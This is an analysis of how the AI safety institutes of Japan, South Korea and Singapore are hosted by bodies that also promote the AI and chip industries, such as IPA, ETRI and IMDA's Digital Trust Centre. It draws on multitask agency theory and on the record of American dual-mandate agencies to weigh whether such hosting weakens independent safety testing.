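# AI safety institutes hosted by industry-promotion bodies in Japan, South Korea and Singapore

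## Who runs the safety institutes, and who hands out the subsidies?

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed technical body that tests AI systems and studies the risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first ones in November 2023, and by the end of 2024 Japan, Singapore and South Korea each had one. The three Asian governments each put their institute under a public body whose main job is to grow the technology industry. These bodies are the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in Japan, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) in South Korea, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in Singapore.

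The placement matters because all three also spend public money on the industry. A ministry that pays a company to build an AI model may be reluctant to hear from its own testers that the model is unsafe. How far this concern applies depends on which body controls which funds. In some of these countries one body runs chips, AI and safety together, but not in all three, as is often assumed.

Each institute sits under a host body, which houses it and employs its staff. A sponsoring ministry (in Singapore, an agency of a ministry) oversees the host and supplies much of its money.

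### What an institute can and cannot do

Most of the institutes' work is measurement and advice. According to the OECD's *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, the Japanese institute builds benchmarks, develops testing protocols, studies how to evaluate models and writes safety guidelines. Its publications include a guide to red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the Singaporean institute focuses on testing whether models stay safe in languages other than English and how AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, go wrong. It has worked with the Korean institute to test whether agents leak data during routine jobs.

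None of the three can license a model, ban one or fine its developer. An institute that finds a dangerous flaw can tell the developer, tell the government or publish, and there its powers end. (The European Union's AI Office, which takes part in the same international network of institutes, is an exception, because it enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models.)

Where legal powers exist, ministries hold them. South Korea has gone furthest of the three. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, and MSIT decides which systems those are. Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, puts the maximum fine at ₩30 million, about $20,000, and notes that fines are suspended for a grace period of at least a year. MSIT, which sponsors the safety institute, is therefore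 also the country's AI regulator, though a mild one so far. Japan relies mainly on soft law, guidelines that companies follow voluntarily. Singapore's best-known instrument, a testing toolkit called AI Verify, is also voluntary.

### Japan: twelve ministries, one secretariat

Japan's top AI policy body is the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister heads and which includes every cabinet minister. It dates from September 2025, so it is newer than the safety institute below it. Ten ministries and agencies and five public technology bodies jointly founded the institute in February 2024, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). By July 2026, twelve ministries and agencies were taking part, including the defence, health, transport and foreign ministries and the National Police Agency (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

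Formally, METI is one of twelve participants. A council led by the Cabinet Office passes down government policy on AI safety and receives reports on the institute's plans and results. A steering committee under the institute's executive director decides on projects. The director, Akiko Murakami, is not a METI official. Murakami came from IBM and the insurance group Sompo, and is still a senior executive at Sompo.

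The secretariat of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has teams for strategy, evaluation and security, is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). The government founded IPA in 1970 to build up a domestic software industry. METI oversees it, jointly since April 2025 with the Digital Agency, which runs the government's own digital reforms. IPA recently changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency, keeping its initials and its Japanese name. It says it made the change because its duties have grown beyond promoting information technology and include "supporting strategic technologies".

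Money can reach the institute by the same route as its staff. For one project with cross-government origins, on safety guides and benchmarks for AI agents and robots, the Cabinet Office transfers funds to METI, METI passes them to IPA as part of its operating grant, and the institute then hires private contractors. One project doesn't establish how the whole budget moves, but it does show that funds can pass through just one of the twelve ministries on the council.

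METI also subsidises AI developers. Its GENIAC programme (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge) helps companies pay for the computing they need to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The first round began in February 2024, the same month the safety institute opened. In later rounds, METI offered to cover two-thirds of eligible costs for small companies and start-ups, and half for large companies.

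### How IPA became a chip investor

IPA had no role in financing chip factories until 2025, when parliament amended the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing, which sets the agency's tasks. IPA may now buy shares in a chipmaker that METI's minister has designated, contribute buildings or equipment to it, and guarantee its debts. It may also guarantee loans to companies that install large servers and cooling equipment for AI. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act for Partially Amending the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing* places these powers within a framework of more than ¥10 trillion in public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. About ¥6 trillion of that is for subsidies and research contracts, and more than ¥4 trillion is for financial support.

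The beneficiary is Rapidus, which a group of large Japanese firms set up in 2022 to make the most advanced logic chips domestically. METI selected it in November 2025. On 27 February 2026 the minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced that the state had invested ¥100 billion in Rapidus through IPA, alongside ¥167.6 billion from 32 companies. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), he put IPA's share of the voting rights at 11.5% and called Rapidus "a national endeavor that cannot afford to fail". Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) reported that the state added ¥150 billion in June, again through IPA, bringing its investment to ¥250 billion.

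In Japan, the agency that houses the safety secretariat now also invests state money in a chipmaker. As a shareholder, it has more at stake than an office that only pays out grants.

A METI document, *指摘事項等* (roughly, "points raised"), sets out how IPA's shares in Rapidus should work. In normal times, IPA's votes may exceed those of the largest private shareholder by no more than one percentage point, just enough to keep IPA the largest voter. If shareholders deadlock over the choice of directors, a share issue or the changes needed for a stock-market listing, IPA may decide after consulting the company and the other shareholders. IPA has stronger rights in an emergency, such as looming insolvency, false accounts or the long incapacity of a key executive. Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026) reported that the state's voting share could rise to 40% if the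 company's management worsened, and that the state also holds a "golden share" that lets it veto key decisions.

These rights come with duties of oversight. IPA's *情報処理の促進に関する法律第 47 条第１項第 13 号及び第 15 号に係る出資等業務基準* (2025), the official standards for the new business, require the agency to monitor the progress of what it finances, keep checking whether the support is still necessary and report to the government. Apart from its role in the safety institute, IPA therefore now has both a promoter's stake in what it finances and an investor's duty to scrutinise it.

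IPA also groups safety work with chip finance in its own planning. In its plan for fiscal 2026, *令和８年度計画*, the safety institute's work is the second item in a chapter on digital infrastructure, and the financing of next-generation chips is the sixth. IPA rates both as high in importance and difficulty. *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革*, a set of slides on management reform by IPA executive officer 俣野 (2026), lists the safety secretariat and the chip and AI financing in one table of duties that the agency has gained since 2024.

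IPA's stake, however, is a small part of what the state spends on Rapidus. METI's *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026), slides for a committee on next-generation chips, put the company's research contracts at about ¥1.7 trillion up to fiscal 2025 and about ¥630 billion for fiscal 2026, all funded through a different METI agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO). IPA's ¥250 billion is roughly a tenth of the combined total. That proportion may change, because METI also plans to use government guarantees to help Rapidus borrow more than ¥2 trillion from private lenders, and the 2025 law makes such guarantees part of IPA's work.

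The chip money also has its own source. The amendment created a separate account for chips and AI, with provision for capital contributions to IPA, as METI explained in *Cabinet Decision on the Bill* (2025). In the accounts at least, money for Rapidus does not come out of IPA's safety testing. But the two activities share a management. In July 2025 IPA appointed executive officers for particular fields, one for financial support and another for AI, and set up a central planning office. According to 俣野, the reform is meant to turn a collection of separate centres into one managed organisation, with board-level reviews of which fields should get more people and money. That aim gives little reason to expect a strict separation between the investment and safety staff.

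There is a further reason for caution. Rapidus makes chips, and the safety institute tests models and the systems that companies build on them. A bad test result would hurt Rapidus only at a distance, by dampening demand for AI. The closer conflict lies one level up, at METI, which oversees the host of the testers and subsidises some of the developers whose models they might test. (Whether the testers have any legal protection is a separate question.)

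### South Korea: the ministry that buys the processors

The Korean chain is simpler. The president's National AI Strategy Committee, which began work in September 2025, discusses national policy and coordinates the ministries. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) carries out much of the policy and oversees the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state laboratory that develops technology for industry. The safety institute, which opened in November 2024, is part of ETRI.

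The National Assembly then passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, which makes the minister of science and ICT responsible for establishing, designating or operating a safety institute. Because the Act gives this choice to the minister rather than to the president or a council of ministries, the institute's governance has no equivalent of Japan's twelve-member arrangement. Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* shows a director, a support section and three working sections. The policy section handles contacts with foreign institutes and AI risks to national security, the framework section classifies risks and runs evaluations, and the research section plans and carries out basic studies.

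MSIT plays a larger and more direct part in building AI than its Japanese counterpart does through GENIAC. MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) summarised the ministry's December 2025 briefing to the president on its plans. In the year those plans covered, the national AI budget would nearly triple, to ₩9.9 trillion ($6.7 billion). MSIT intended to start building a National AI Computing Center and to secure 260,000 advanced GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models. It had also picked five companies to develop a Korean foundation model, which it wanted to release as open source and get into the world's top ten.

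For AI models, the overlap is closest in South Korea. The government chose the developers, set them a target in a world ranking and promised to find processors. MSIT, the ministry in charge of the effort, also oversees the institute that has the skills to test the results. ETRI itself gives out no subsidies on this scale. As a laboratory, it mostly receives public research money, so it depends on MSIT in a way that a grant-giving agency would not.

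Chips are different because most of the help for chip factories comes from outside MSIT. The trade and industry ministry runs industrial policy for the sector, manufacturers get tax credits for their investments, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank lends to them. MSIT does pay for chip research. Lee reports an MSIT plan from March 2026 for ₩8.6 trillion of research and development in "national strategic technologies", a group that includes semiconductors. Korea's safety institute therefore shares a ministry with funding for chip research, but largely not with subsidies for chip factories.

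### Singapore: an existing research centre with a second title

In May 2024 Singapore designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. IMDA had launched the centre in June 2022 to develop "trust technologies", such as methods for sharing data without exposing personal information and tools for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists other purposes, including helping companies turn research into "market-ready solutions" and training 100 specialists.

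The minister for digital development and information heads the ministry responsible for IMDA, which is a statutory board, a public agency with its own legal identity. Within the safety institute, IMDA is "the overall government agency". It develops baseline policy and deals with foreign governments and institutes, while the DTC does the technical work. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which belongs to the prime minister's office, gave the DTC a joint grant of S$50 million from October 2022. The DTC, which hosts the institute, is a university centre and is further from the ministry than IPA or ETRI, but IMDA funds it, works with it and represents it abroad.

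IMDA also promotes AI models and their use. It supports MERaLiON, a language model for Southeast Asian languages developed by the state research agency A*STAR. In 2025 IMDA and A*STAR launched a consortium to promote its adoption, with members such as Microsoft, the ride-hailing company Grab and the bank DBS. TechNode Global reported that the minister, Josephine Teo, presented the consortium at the same event as an agreement between the Singaporean and French safety institutes, so the government evidently sees the two as parts of one programme.

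The Economic Development Board, not IMDA, runs Singapore's chip incentives. It answers to the Ministry of Trade and Industry and negotiates tax concessions and grants with companies that want to build plants in the country. IMDA supports an AI model from a public laboratory and encourages companies to adopt it, whereas South Korea's MSIT had private companies compete to build a national champion.

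### Where the shorthand holds

The description "one body for chips, AI and safety" fits Japan best. It is accurate for METI and, since the Rapidus investment, partly accurate for IPA, which has the safety secretariat, shares in a chipmaker and the power to guarantee loans for AI computing. Even in Japan, it leaves out the Cabinet Office's council and NEDO's much larger contracts. South Korea has one body for AI and safety, plus chip research, while Singapore's covers only AI and safety. Arguments about the independence of safety testing that rely on chip subsidies apply to Japan. For South Korea and Singapore, such arguments have to rely on funding for AI models, and they are much stronger for South Korea.

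| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the chain | AI Strategic Headquarters (prime minister); Cabinet Office leads the institute's council | National AI Strategy Committee (president) | Ministry of Digital Development and Information |
| Sponsoring ministry or agency | METI, with the Digital Agency | MSIT | IMDA |
| Host body | IPA | ETRI | DTC, at Nanyang Technological University |
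| Start of the institute | February 2024 | November 2024 | May 2024 (designation of the DTC) |
| Support for AI models and computing | METI; IPA for loan guarantees | MSIT | IMDA, with A*STAR |
| Support for chips | METI, through NEDO (research) and IPA (shares, guarantees) | Mainly the trade and industry ministry; MSIT for research | Economic Development Board |

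## Why were the institutes put there, and how do officials defend it?

All three governments have said more about why they wanted a safety institute than about why they put it where they did. For Japan and South Korea, the reasons for the location have to be pieced together from minutes, press briefings and later remarks by the people in charge. For Singapore, they mostly have to be inferred.

### Japan: eight weeks from announcement to opening

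Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Japanese institute on 21 December 2023, at a meeting of the government's AI Strategy Council. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), he said that international concern about AI safety was growing and that Japan needed a body to work with the new British and American institutes on evaluation methods and standards. He wanted it to open by about January 2024 and did not name a host. He also asked the council to keep discussing how to advance the regulation and use of AI together.

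Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* reported that the government also envisaged the institute as an accreditation body for AI companies. That idea had disappeared by the launch on 14 February. The provisional list of duties in METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) covers research on standards, evaluation methods and cooperation with foreign institutes. Putting an accreditation body under the ministry that subsidises some AI companies would have been much harder to justify, because such a body decides which companies pass.

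In its release, METI placed the institute inside IPA and promised it the knowledge and networks the ministry had built up through IPA and another of its bodies, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). That promise does not quite explain why METI chose IPA. In July 2024 Kenji Hiramoto, who was both head of IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center and the institute's deputy director, said in answer to questions from a seminar audience that one reason was IPA's existing Security Center, whose research already dealt with AI.

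Asked whether AI risks differ from ordinary computer risks, Hiramoto replied that they hardly do, apart from some additions, such as whether a generated image can get past face recognition. On that view, an agency with long experience of computer security is a sensible host for the institute. It is a less obvious choice if the main worry is models that have dangerous military uses or that people cannot control, both of which were on the British institute's list of priorities.

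Neither the minutes nor the launch release mentions comparing IPA with a new agency, or with AIST and the other public research bodies that joined as partners. A new agency of IPA's legal type would have needed its own act of parliament. Given Kishida's deadline, that probably ruled out a new agency, but officials did not say so.

### South Korea: the host first, the plan later

President Yoon Suk-yeol announced the Korean institute on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. An official in Yoon's office said that the government was still discussing "where and how to set it up", according to Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. The official said it would be a national research institution because AI was developing very fast. Companies such as Samsung and Naver, and several universities, had their own safety centres, and the government meant to work through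 these as well. Officials publicly discussed the roles of the state, companies and universities, but named no rival sites for the institute.

A day later the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, named ETRI as the institute's host. In the remarks quoted in Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), he spoke of public anxiety about AI's risks but gave no reason for choosing ETRI.

The government's review produced a detailed plan in October. Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported that officials had visited Britain, the United States and Japan, and that advisory and preparatory committees had then worked out the institute's vision, functions and operations. The institute would be a new unit within ETRI, with offices in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul. One of its three goals was to help domestic AI companies make their products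 safe. Lee had named ETRI as the host five months earlier, so the committees seem to have decided what the institute would do, but not which body would host it.

That summer, 유, 노 and colleagues (2024) at Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute surveyed foreign AI safety institutes in *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점*. They described a British institute run like a start-up inside a ministry, with direct access to the minister, and an American one inside the national standards agency, which had already written a risk-management framework for AI. For Japan, they pointed to IPA's work on evaluating and certifying IT security. They wanted a legal basis for bringing in private-sector talent, and safety rules that would not shrink the industry. They did not compare possible hosts in Korea.

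South Korea's AI Basic Act passed a month after the institute opened, too late to influence the choice of host. Its clause putting the science minister in charge of the institute gave a legal basis to a body the ministry had already set up.

### Singapore: a new title for a working centre

Singapore's announcement (IMDA 2024) is dated 22 May, the same day as Lee's briefing in Seoul. At the summit the day before, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and eight other signatories had agreed to encourage the creation or expansion of public safety institutes and to link them in a network. The timing suggests that one motive was to join the network, which required having an institute.

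The Digital Trust Centre could fill that place at once, without a new organisation, because it already had researchers, funding and two years of relevant work. As a small state with few specialists, Singapore also had particular reason not to split them between two centres. These reasons are inferred from the circumstances. IMDA appears to see no tension in the link with industry promotion. It says that as a regulator it seeks "a vibrant business environment where businesses thrive and consumer interests are protected".

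### The official case

Put together, the officials' remarks and choices amount to an argument with four premises:

1. An existing body can open an institute quickly.
2. It already employs people with the right technical skills.
3. Companies trust it, and will therefore cooperate and give access to their models.
4. An institute that cannot regulate needs no separation from the promotion of industry.

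Only the point about skills comes from an official explaining the choice of host. The rest is reconstructed from deadlines, launch statements and directors' descriptions of their work. Officials have often said that the institutes are not regulators, but their words and actions only imply that the institutes therefore don't need to be separate from industry promotion.

The Japan AI Safety Institute also argues, in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), that operating as part of a government agency lets it promote national policy on AI safety directly. This is a good reason to be inside government, but it applies equally to agencies that don't promote industry. Britain's institute is also inside government, as part of a ministry.

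### Was it quicker?

Using existing bodies as hosts did help the institutes open quickly. Japan's launched 55 days after it was announced, only two weeks past Kishida's target, although it was not in full operation until April. South Korea took six months, and Singapore's centre was already at work. But Britain also moved fast by converting an existing task force, which had reported directly to the prime minister. The need for speed is therefore an argument for starting from an existing unit, but not necessarily one in an industry-promotion body.

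The Japanese institute may since have lost some of the time it saved at the start. It calls itself a "virtual organization", and its many partners have different rules and systems for handling information. In its 2026 report, the institute says that its layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. The dozen ministries on its council are probably more to blame for this than IPA.

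### Did the hosts have the staff?

The hosts had few staff to spare. Japan formed the institute's secretariat from five teams within IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center, according to the Cabinet Office's founding paper, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024). The institute's director also held another job. Two weeks after the launch, Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for science and technology policy, asked other ministries and research bodies to help with staffing, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the first liaison meeting, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回） 議事要旨* (2024).

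In July 2024 the institute had 25 or 26 people, according to Hiramoto's seminar talk, *AI 規制について* (2024). By March 2026 it had about 30, some of them part-time, against roughly 200 at the British institute. IPA had more than 600 specialists, according to Hiramoto's *Data related activities in AISI and IPA* (2025), but most of them evidently did other work. As prime minister, Takaichi has since told ministers to aim for 200 staff at the institute, in an order quoted in the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*. That target is hard to reconcile with the idea that the host could supply what the institute needed.

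South Korea's institute also had few staff when it opened on 27 November 2024. The October plan called for ten people from ETRI, plus staff on loan from elsewhere, but ETRI had sent eight, with plans for 18 by January and about 30 eventually. The British institute had about 130 people at the time. Asia Economy attributed "some limitations" to the Korean institute's status as an ETRI affiliate, and reported a view that it had too few people for international cooperation and thorough safety work.

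The newspaper did not explain how being part of ETRI caused the shortage. Pay is the most likely link, since the same article noted that British salaries reached ₩200 million a year, which made it easier to attract talent. The Korean institute's careers page, *AISI Career*, sends applicants to ETRI's recruitment site, so they presumably join on ETRI's terms. The Japanese institute also attributes its staffing problem to limits on civil servants' pay, along with a general shortage of AI specialists. These limits come with public employment rather than industrial promotion as such, so a new agency under ordinary civil-service rules might have struggled just as much. Still, the hosts were supposed to solve the staffing problem, and in both countries they did so only for the first few months.

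### Do companies open their models?

An industry-friendly host should help an institute get access to developers' models for testing, especially before release. Developers may hesitate to show unfinished work to an office that could punish them, so an institute with ties to the industry and no power over it should seem safer.

The institutes sought support from companies from the start. Akiko Murakami, the Japanese institute's director, offered it a network of contacts in research, software and business. At the Korean institute's opening, 24 companies and other organisations formed a consortium around the institute, and the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency".

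Two years later, Kim described the results in a ZDNet Korea interview, reported by 김 (2026) in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. Kim said that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate something, and that access still has to be secured through diplomacy and rules.

That comes close to directly refuting the premise, and it comes from the official best placed to know. Kim said the institute had still evaluated the models in the government's programme to build a Korean foundation model, and had taken part in assessments before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly put AI to use. The state programme and the National Assembly don't show much about what private developers will volunteer. Kakao is better evidence for the official case, but a single domestic firm is weak support. The mention of diplomacy suggests that access is hardest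 to get from foreign developers.

Japan's institute has had more success in winning companies' goodwill than in getting their models to test. About ten companies joined a task force on its evaluation software, and more than 30 organisations take part in its working groups on practical uses. In October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Later that year, the governing Liberal Democratic Party's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) made it a goal that developers around the world should commission the institute to test frontier models, the most advanced ones, before release. This implies that they were not already doing so. In March 2026 the institute reported that its British and American counterparts were evaluating models with companies, and that Japan "needs to explore cooperation" of this kind.

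This doesn't prove that the hosts put developers off. The companies with the most advanced models are mostly American, and they have their own reasons to deal first with Washington and London. By May 2024 the British institute, which isn't a regulator either, had published tests of five large language models. An institute without the power to punish can evidently have good or poor access. But the Korean and Japanese experience undercuts the claim that closeness to industry would bring access by itself.

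### If an institute cannot regulate, does it need distance?

Hiramoto called innovation and safety two wheels of the same cart, and described the Japanese institute as technical support for the parts of government that do regulate. Kim made the same distinction in 2026, saying that the institute neither approves nor stops releases.

This defence has merit because an institute that cannot issue licences or fines cannot favour companies as a regulator with industry ties might, by granting a licence it should refuse or waiving a fine. If safety work also helps companies sell their products, as both directors believe, a host that knows the companies may even do it better.

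The weakness in this defence is that a tester can still favour companies through its choice of which models to examine, how hard to test them and what to publish. By Kim's own account, companies and the government use the institute's evidence to decide whether to release a product or restrict a dangerous feature. If that evidence understates the risks, their decisions will be too lenient.

The page on the British institute in Japan's founding paper says that the government there would carry out external evaluations independently of commercial pressure. Britain therefore saw a use for independence even in a body without regulatory powers. The pages on the Japanese institute contain no matching commitment, and at that stage they gave it methods and standards to study rather than developers' models to judge. A later Cabinet Office paper nonetheless calls the Japanese institute a public third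 party that verifies the safety of AI from an expert and neutral position. Lacking the power to regulate does not make a body neutral, so neutrality has to come from other arrangements, such as rules on publication or a director whom the ministry cannot easily remove.

The argument was also stronger in 2024 than it is now. The Japanese institute plans to build facilities for third-party evaluation, give technical support to government investigations (into deepfakes, for instance) under Japan's 2025 AI law, and supply information that helps keep high-risk AI products off the market. In South Korea, the ministry that oversees the institute has become the AI regulator. Ministries still make the decisions in both countries, but they may increasingly base them on the institutes' findings.

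## What tends to happen when one body both promotes and checks an industry?

The more ministries rely on the institutes' findings, the more it matters whether a host that promotes the industry will weaken those findings. A body has a dual mandate if it must, by law or in practice, both promote an industry and check its risks. Many older agencies have had one, including regulators of nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil. The usual worry is capture, the tendency of a public body to serve the industry it should check. But safety work can also be neglected in an agency with honest staff, because its results are harder to see.

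### Why effort drifts towards measurable work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to test scores. This makes teachers work harder, but critics of such schemes argue that teachers will drill the basic skills the tests cover and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

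A toy example, simpler than anything in the paper, carries the idea over to a ministry. An official divides effort between promotion, *p*, and safety, *s*. Each unit of promotion brings a reward of 4, in budget, praise or career prospects, and each unit of safety work brings 1. Effort is tiring, and every extra unit costs more than the last. The official chooses *p* and *s*, neither of them below zero, to maximise

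4*p* + 1*s* − (*p* + *s*)²/2.

Fatigue depends only on total effort, so an hour of safety work is exactly as tiring as an hour of promotion but earns a quarter as much. The official therefore does no safety work (*s* = 0), even though safety carries a fifth of the combined rewards. The official's net payoff is then 4*p* − *p*²/2, which is largest at *p* = 4, where the added fatigue from more promotion equals the added reward.

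If safety instead goes to a separate official, at the same weak reward of 1, that official maximises *s* − *s*²/2 and supplies *s* = 1, while promotion stays at 4. Safety improves because the second official has no more rewarding task to do. Hiring a second person would not be enough by itself, since two officials who each held both tasks would produce eight units of promotion and still no safety.

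A small increase in the reward for safety would not lead an official who holds both tasks to work on safety. Even tripling that reward, from 1 to 3, would leave safety effort, *s*, at zero. Lowering the reward for promotion would work, but with both rewards at 1, total effort would fall from 4 to 1, and the official would be indifferent to how it is divided between the two tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derived a general version of this trade-off. When the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, and wants some of both, the best reward for task 1 is

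(*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are the rates at which each task's own marginal cost climbs. The worker's dislike of risk is *r*, and σ² is the error in measuring task 1. If the tasks compete, *C*₁₂ is positive, and the best reward for the measurable task falls as the unmeasurable one becomes more valuable. In one version of the model, where the job is worthless without the unmeasurable task, the best contract is a flat wage with no bonus at all. (The paper assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks.)

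For governments, this implies that a ministry responsible for safety should face only mild pressure to promote the industry. South Korea has done roughly the opposite by giving its science ministry a target that anyone can check, which is to get a Korean model into the world's top ten.

### When combining the tasks does no harm

The example rests on two assumptions: that safety results are hard to measure, and that promotion and safety compete for the same effort.

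The reward for safety stays low because safety is hard to measure. A minister can count processors and start-ups, but not accidents that were prevented. If governments could measure safety well, they could reward it as strongly as promotion, and the case for separating the two roles would weaken. Much of the institutes' own work, on benchmarks and testing protocols, is an attempt to make safety measurable. If that work succeeded, it would matter less which body hosts the institutes, provided that someone above them chose to reward what they measured.

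A different cost, *p*²/2 + *s*²/2 + *cps*, makes it easier to explore the competition between the tasks. Here *c* sets how much one task interferes with the other, and the original example is the case *c* = 1. At *c* = 0 the tasks don't interfere, and one official with both jobs supplies *p* = 4 and *s* = 1, just as two separate officials would. Safety effort shrinks as *c* rises and reaches zero at *c* = ¼, so even mild competition eliminates it. When *c* is negative, effort on one task makes the other easier. At *c* = −½ the combined official chooses *p* = 6 and *s* = 4, four times a specialist's safety effort for the same reward, so splitting the job would be a mistake.

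This last case is close to the officials' argument for their choice of hosts, which is that people who know the companies make better testers and that safe products sell. Whether they are right depends on the kind of testing. A company benefits when testers check whether the customer-service agent it sells leaks personal data, but not when they report, a week before launch, that its flagship model gives useful help with weapons. A promotional host is therefore likely to be good at supporting testing that companies would welcome anyway, and poor at supporting testing that delays or embarrasses them.

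Holmstrom and Milgrom also studied how to group tasks into jobs. In their model, if one of two workers is to put in more effort, the employer should give that worker the tasks that are easiest to monitor and the other worker the hardest. The employer can then offer strong rewards for the measurable work without drawing effort away from the rest. The model assumes that tasks can be divided freely. That isn't always possible, since a factory worker can always trade care for speed on the same piece of work, but subsidising an AI model and testing it are easy to assign to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a milder remedy for cases where performance is hard to measure, which is to bar people from competing activities instead of paying them more for the neglected one. For a safety institute, that could mean a rule that its staff take no part in promotion, even if they stay in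 the same building.

### From one official to a whole agency

Agencies do not earn bonuses, but *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009), a law-review article on American agencies with several goals, argues that politicians have rough equivalents. Congress can cut an agency's budget, shrink its jurisdiction or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing, and the president can dismiss appointees. These tools are less precise than pay and take up politicians' time, but they still push agencies towards work their overseers can see.

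Biber concluded that an agency tends to neglect a goal whose results are hard to measure when it interferes with goals whose results are easier to measure. This can happen without regulatory capture, and even when the agency wants the same things as the legislature. The legislature can't be sure that it does, so it monitors the agency, and the monitoring distorts the agency's priorities. Conflicting goals are common. The Federal Aviation Administration had to both develop air transport and keep it safe, and the Food and Drug Administration has to approve drugs both quickly and carefully. An agency could in principle solve the problem by developing better measures of the neglected goal, but Biber argued, mainly from the case of the US Forest Service, that habit and professional culture often prevent agencies from doing so.

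Biber described several options for legislators who want to correct the imbalance. They can take decisions back from the agency, split it, order it to develop better measures, or have another agency monitor it. The monitoring agency may only be able to comment, which Biber called the "agency as lobbyist" model, or it may be able to block decisions, as an "agency as regulator". The US Fish and Wildlife Service has something like this blocking power when other agencies' projects threaten endangered species. Binding review is more effective than comment alone, but it brings delay and litigation.

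An AI safety institute resembles Biber's lobbyist, because others may ignore its findings. But the lobbyist is useful because it belongs to a different agency with its own mission. An institute inside the promoting body has just as little power and lacks that separation. Japan's cross-government council partly makes up for this, but Korea's institute has no equivalent.

### What the American record shows

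The most direct test of dual mandates is a doctoral thesis by the political scientist Christopher Carrigan. *Structured to Fail?* (2012) compares 144 US federal agencies using the White House budget office's scores, from 0 to 100, for how well programmes met their goals between 2002 and 2008. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with another major function averaged 47.9, while the other 106 averaged 56.9. If the two groups did not really differ, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for funding and either the agencies' political leanings or their departments.

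That supports the critics of dual mandates, but it fits the multitask model less well than it first appears to. If agencies were neglecting regulation in favour of their other work, the other work should score better, but in the combined agencies regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and the rest 48.2, so both did about equally badly. Carrigan considered confusion among staff as an explanation. In combined agencies, 29% of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, against about 32% elsewhere, but this accounted for only part of the gap in scores. The scores covered goals that officials had written down and could rate, so they would miss neglect of anything that nobody measured. Many of the 38 agencies also combined regulation with functions other than promoting an industry.

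In the later book of the same name, *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2017) challenged the popular view that combined mandates explain disasters. Combined agencies do worse on average, but dividing them can be worse still, because work towards conflicting goals may need close coordination. Carrigan argued that internal walls can reduce the conflict but also block the cooperation that justified combining the functions. This is less of a dilemma for IPA, because the expertise that Hiramoto cited in its favour was in computer security, not chip finance. A wall between the safety secretariat and the staff who manage the stake in Rapidus would therefore do little to hinder the testers.

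Carrigan's main case was the Minerals Management Service, the American agency that leased offshore oil fields, regulated drilling and collected the government's revenue from it. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. A month after the spill began, the Department of the Interior announced that it would break up the agency. Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, called the agency's missions "distinct and conflicting". As The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) pointed out, the decision implied that separating the functions would have made the accident less likely.

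Carrigan found little sign that collecting revenue had softened the regulation. The revenue group worked from Colorado, with its own systems, far from the offshore inspectors. The two groups competed for money, and an increase for one often came with a cut for the other. Offshore staff had failed to pass on production data that the revenue auditors needed. Before 2010, most of the criticism from Congress concerned revenue collection, while the offshore side won awards. If either function was suffering for the sake of the other, it seemed to be revenue collection.

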